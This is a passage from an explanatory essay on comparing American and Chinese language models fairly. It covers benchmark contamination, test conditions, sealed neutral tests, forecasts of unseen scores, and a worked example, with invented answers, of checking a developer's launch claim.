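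Comparing editions should help detect contamination, because older papers have had more time to get into a model's training data. Kimi lost 18 points between September and October, while Opus 5.5 lost only 2. Contamination could explain Kimi's drop, but so could chance, because each edition has only about 50 questions. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's results are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after the model's release, which is evidence against large contamination in either group.

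In BrokenArXiv, another MathArena test, models must try to prove claims that recent papers have shown to be false. A model gets full marks for pointing out the error and two-thirds for saying that it has no proof. Kimi scored between 58% and 64% in the three editions, less than a model would get by always saying that it has no proof. But it beat Gemini 4 Argon by 10 to 18 points each time, although Gemini had beaten it by 18 to 37 points on ArXivMath. Both tests use fresh questions from research papers, so the reversal is good evidence that no single distance exists.

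A contest's problems are certain to be new only to models that existed before it. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61%, Kimi K2.6 scored 51% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. But the two Chinese models came out in April, so only Claude was certain not to have been trained on the problems. The contest also had only six problems, too few for a reliable comparison. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad had the same limitation. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a maker of coding software, ran eight models on that contest and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold.

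A benchmark with new questions can still have unfair test conditions. MathArena once allowed 20 tool calls for each problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Some open-weight models often came close to this limit, while closed models were better at following the instruction to stay within it. When MathArena raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The original scores had made DeepSeek look much further behind in mathematics than it was.

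### A sealed test from a neutral body

MathArena publishes its questions, so it has to keep replacing them. A test with secret questions stays useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures it.

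There are at least two precedents for keeping test material secret. The College Board keeps current questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test, confidential, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software from many vendors on the same hidden data in a standard environment, and often keeps the data secret even after the test.

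These precedents don't fully solve the problem for language models. A student can remember only a few SAT questions, whereas the developer of a closed model receives every question. Chinese developers also might not accept NIST as neutral, because it is an American agency and CAISI is part of it.

No sealed test of language models seems to exist yet that covers both American and Chinese developers and is independent of both sides. Institutes in the two countries could create one by each writing half the questions. Before the test, they could publish a digital fingerprint of every question, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the question later. They could then test all the models within a few days and publish the questions, so that no company would gain an advantage from having kept a copy. However, they would have to write a new test each time.

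Comparing the two halves would show whether it matters who wrote each half. If Chinese models were far behind only on the American half, that would support the complaint that evaluators favor the models they know best. If they were equally far behind on both halves, and further behind than on matched public tests, inflated public scores would be a better explanation. The institutes would also have to agree on hosts and harnesses.

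MathArena has tried something similar on a small scale. Its researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each generate 65 questions from research papers, then tested those three models and a smaller DeepSeek model on every set. The four models ranked in the same order on all three sets, and Gemini did worst on its own questions. This is some evidence that models don't favour themselves when they write questions, but it doesn't address an institute's choice of subjects.

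### Forecasts of unseen results

Forecasts can test whether public scores are inflated, and they don't require a matched copy of every benchmark. An analyst uses a model's public scores to predict its results on tasks it hasn't attempted, publishes the predictions, and then runs the model on those tasks. If trailing developers inflate their scores more, their models should fall short of the forecasts by more than the leaders' models do. If poor hosting or an unsuitable harness causes the shortfall, it should disappear when the analyst fixes the set-up. If the gap between developers varies by subject, a model should beat its forecasts in some subjects and fall short in others.

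Public scores predict other public scores fairly well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 models, they fitted their method only to models released earlier, added five of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 4.8 points, which is slightly too low because the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with no error. In a similar exercise on MathArena's research tests, Dekoninck and colleagues predicted models' average scores on withheld tests with a mean error of 5.5 points.

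Forecasts are much worse when the forecaster has no scores for the model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students predicted scores from written descriptions of the tests. Their average error was 19.6 points, hardly better than the 21.7 points they would have got by guessing the overall average every time.

An error of about 5 points is small enough for the method to be useful. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.8 points, an average shortfall of 4 points would reach two standard errors after about 13 independent forecasts. In practice it would take more forecasts, spread over several models, because forecasts for one model tend to be wrong in the same direction.

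The analyst would also have to report the direction of the errors. A median error of 4.8 points leaves out the sign of each error, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's models usually do worse than forecast and OpenAI's better.

Accurate forecasts could also hide inflated scores. If a developer inflates its scores on every public benchmark, its scores on some of them will predict the others well, so the tasks to be forecast have to be new or sealed. A forecasting method can also be fitted to past results in which a developer's models do badly on private tests, and it would then predict the shortfall correctly and show the analyst no error. Fitting the method only to frontier developers' models would avoid this, although those models might have different strengths from trailing developers' models.

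### Checking a launch claim

Suppose a trailing developer announces that its new model is "two points behind the frontier". In its launch post, the model averages 84% on five public coding and mathematics tests, and a leading closed model averages 86%. The table lists questions that a reader interested in general ability should ask, with invented answers, starting with the question that changes the estimate most.

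| Question | Answer | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests cover a broad enough range of work? | No. An outside evaluator also tested law, hacking and long office projects, and found an average gap of 10 points. | 10 points |
| Does the gap stay the same on new questions? | No. Half of the outsider's tests are public. On fresh versions of those, the gap widens by 6 points more than it does for control models, which adds 3 points to the average. | 13 points |
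| Did both models run under suitable conditions? | No. The outsider used a poor host, and the new model gains 2 points on its developer's own service. | 11 points |
| Is the comparison with the best frontier model? | No. Another company's model scores 1 point higher on the same tests. | 12 points |
| How large is the margin of error? | About 3 points either way. | 9 to 15 points |
| Has the developer disclosed how much of the tests was in its training data? | No. | 9 to 15 points |

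The range of work comes first because it can change the estimate a lot, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis revised its index. A reader who wants the model only for coding can skip this question and begin with fresh coding tasks. Test conditions should come first when the gap depends heavily on the harness, as it does on Terminal-Bench 4.

The table leaves out whether the developer published only its best results, because the reader has already replaced the launch table with an outsider's tests. If nobody else has tested the model, selective publication matters, and the reader can't answer most of the questions in the table. The estimate should then be much less certain, and probably larger than two points, since a developer has an incentive to choose tests that suit its model.

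Disclosure of how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests comes last because it rarely distinguishes one developer from another. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on this overlap. A missing figure is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's scores are more inflated than its rivals'.
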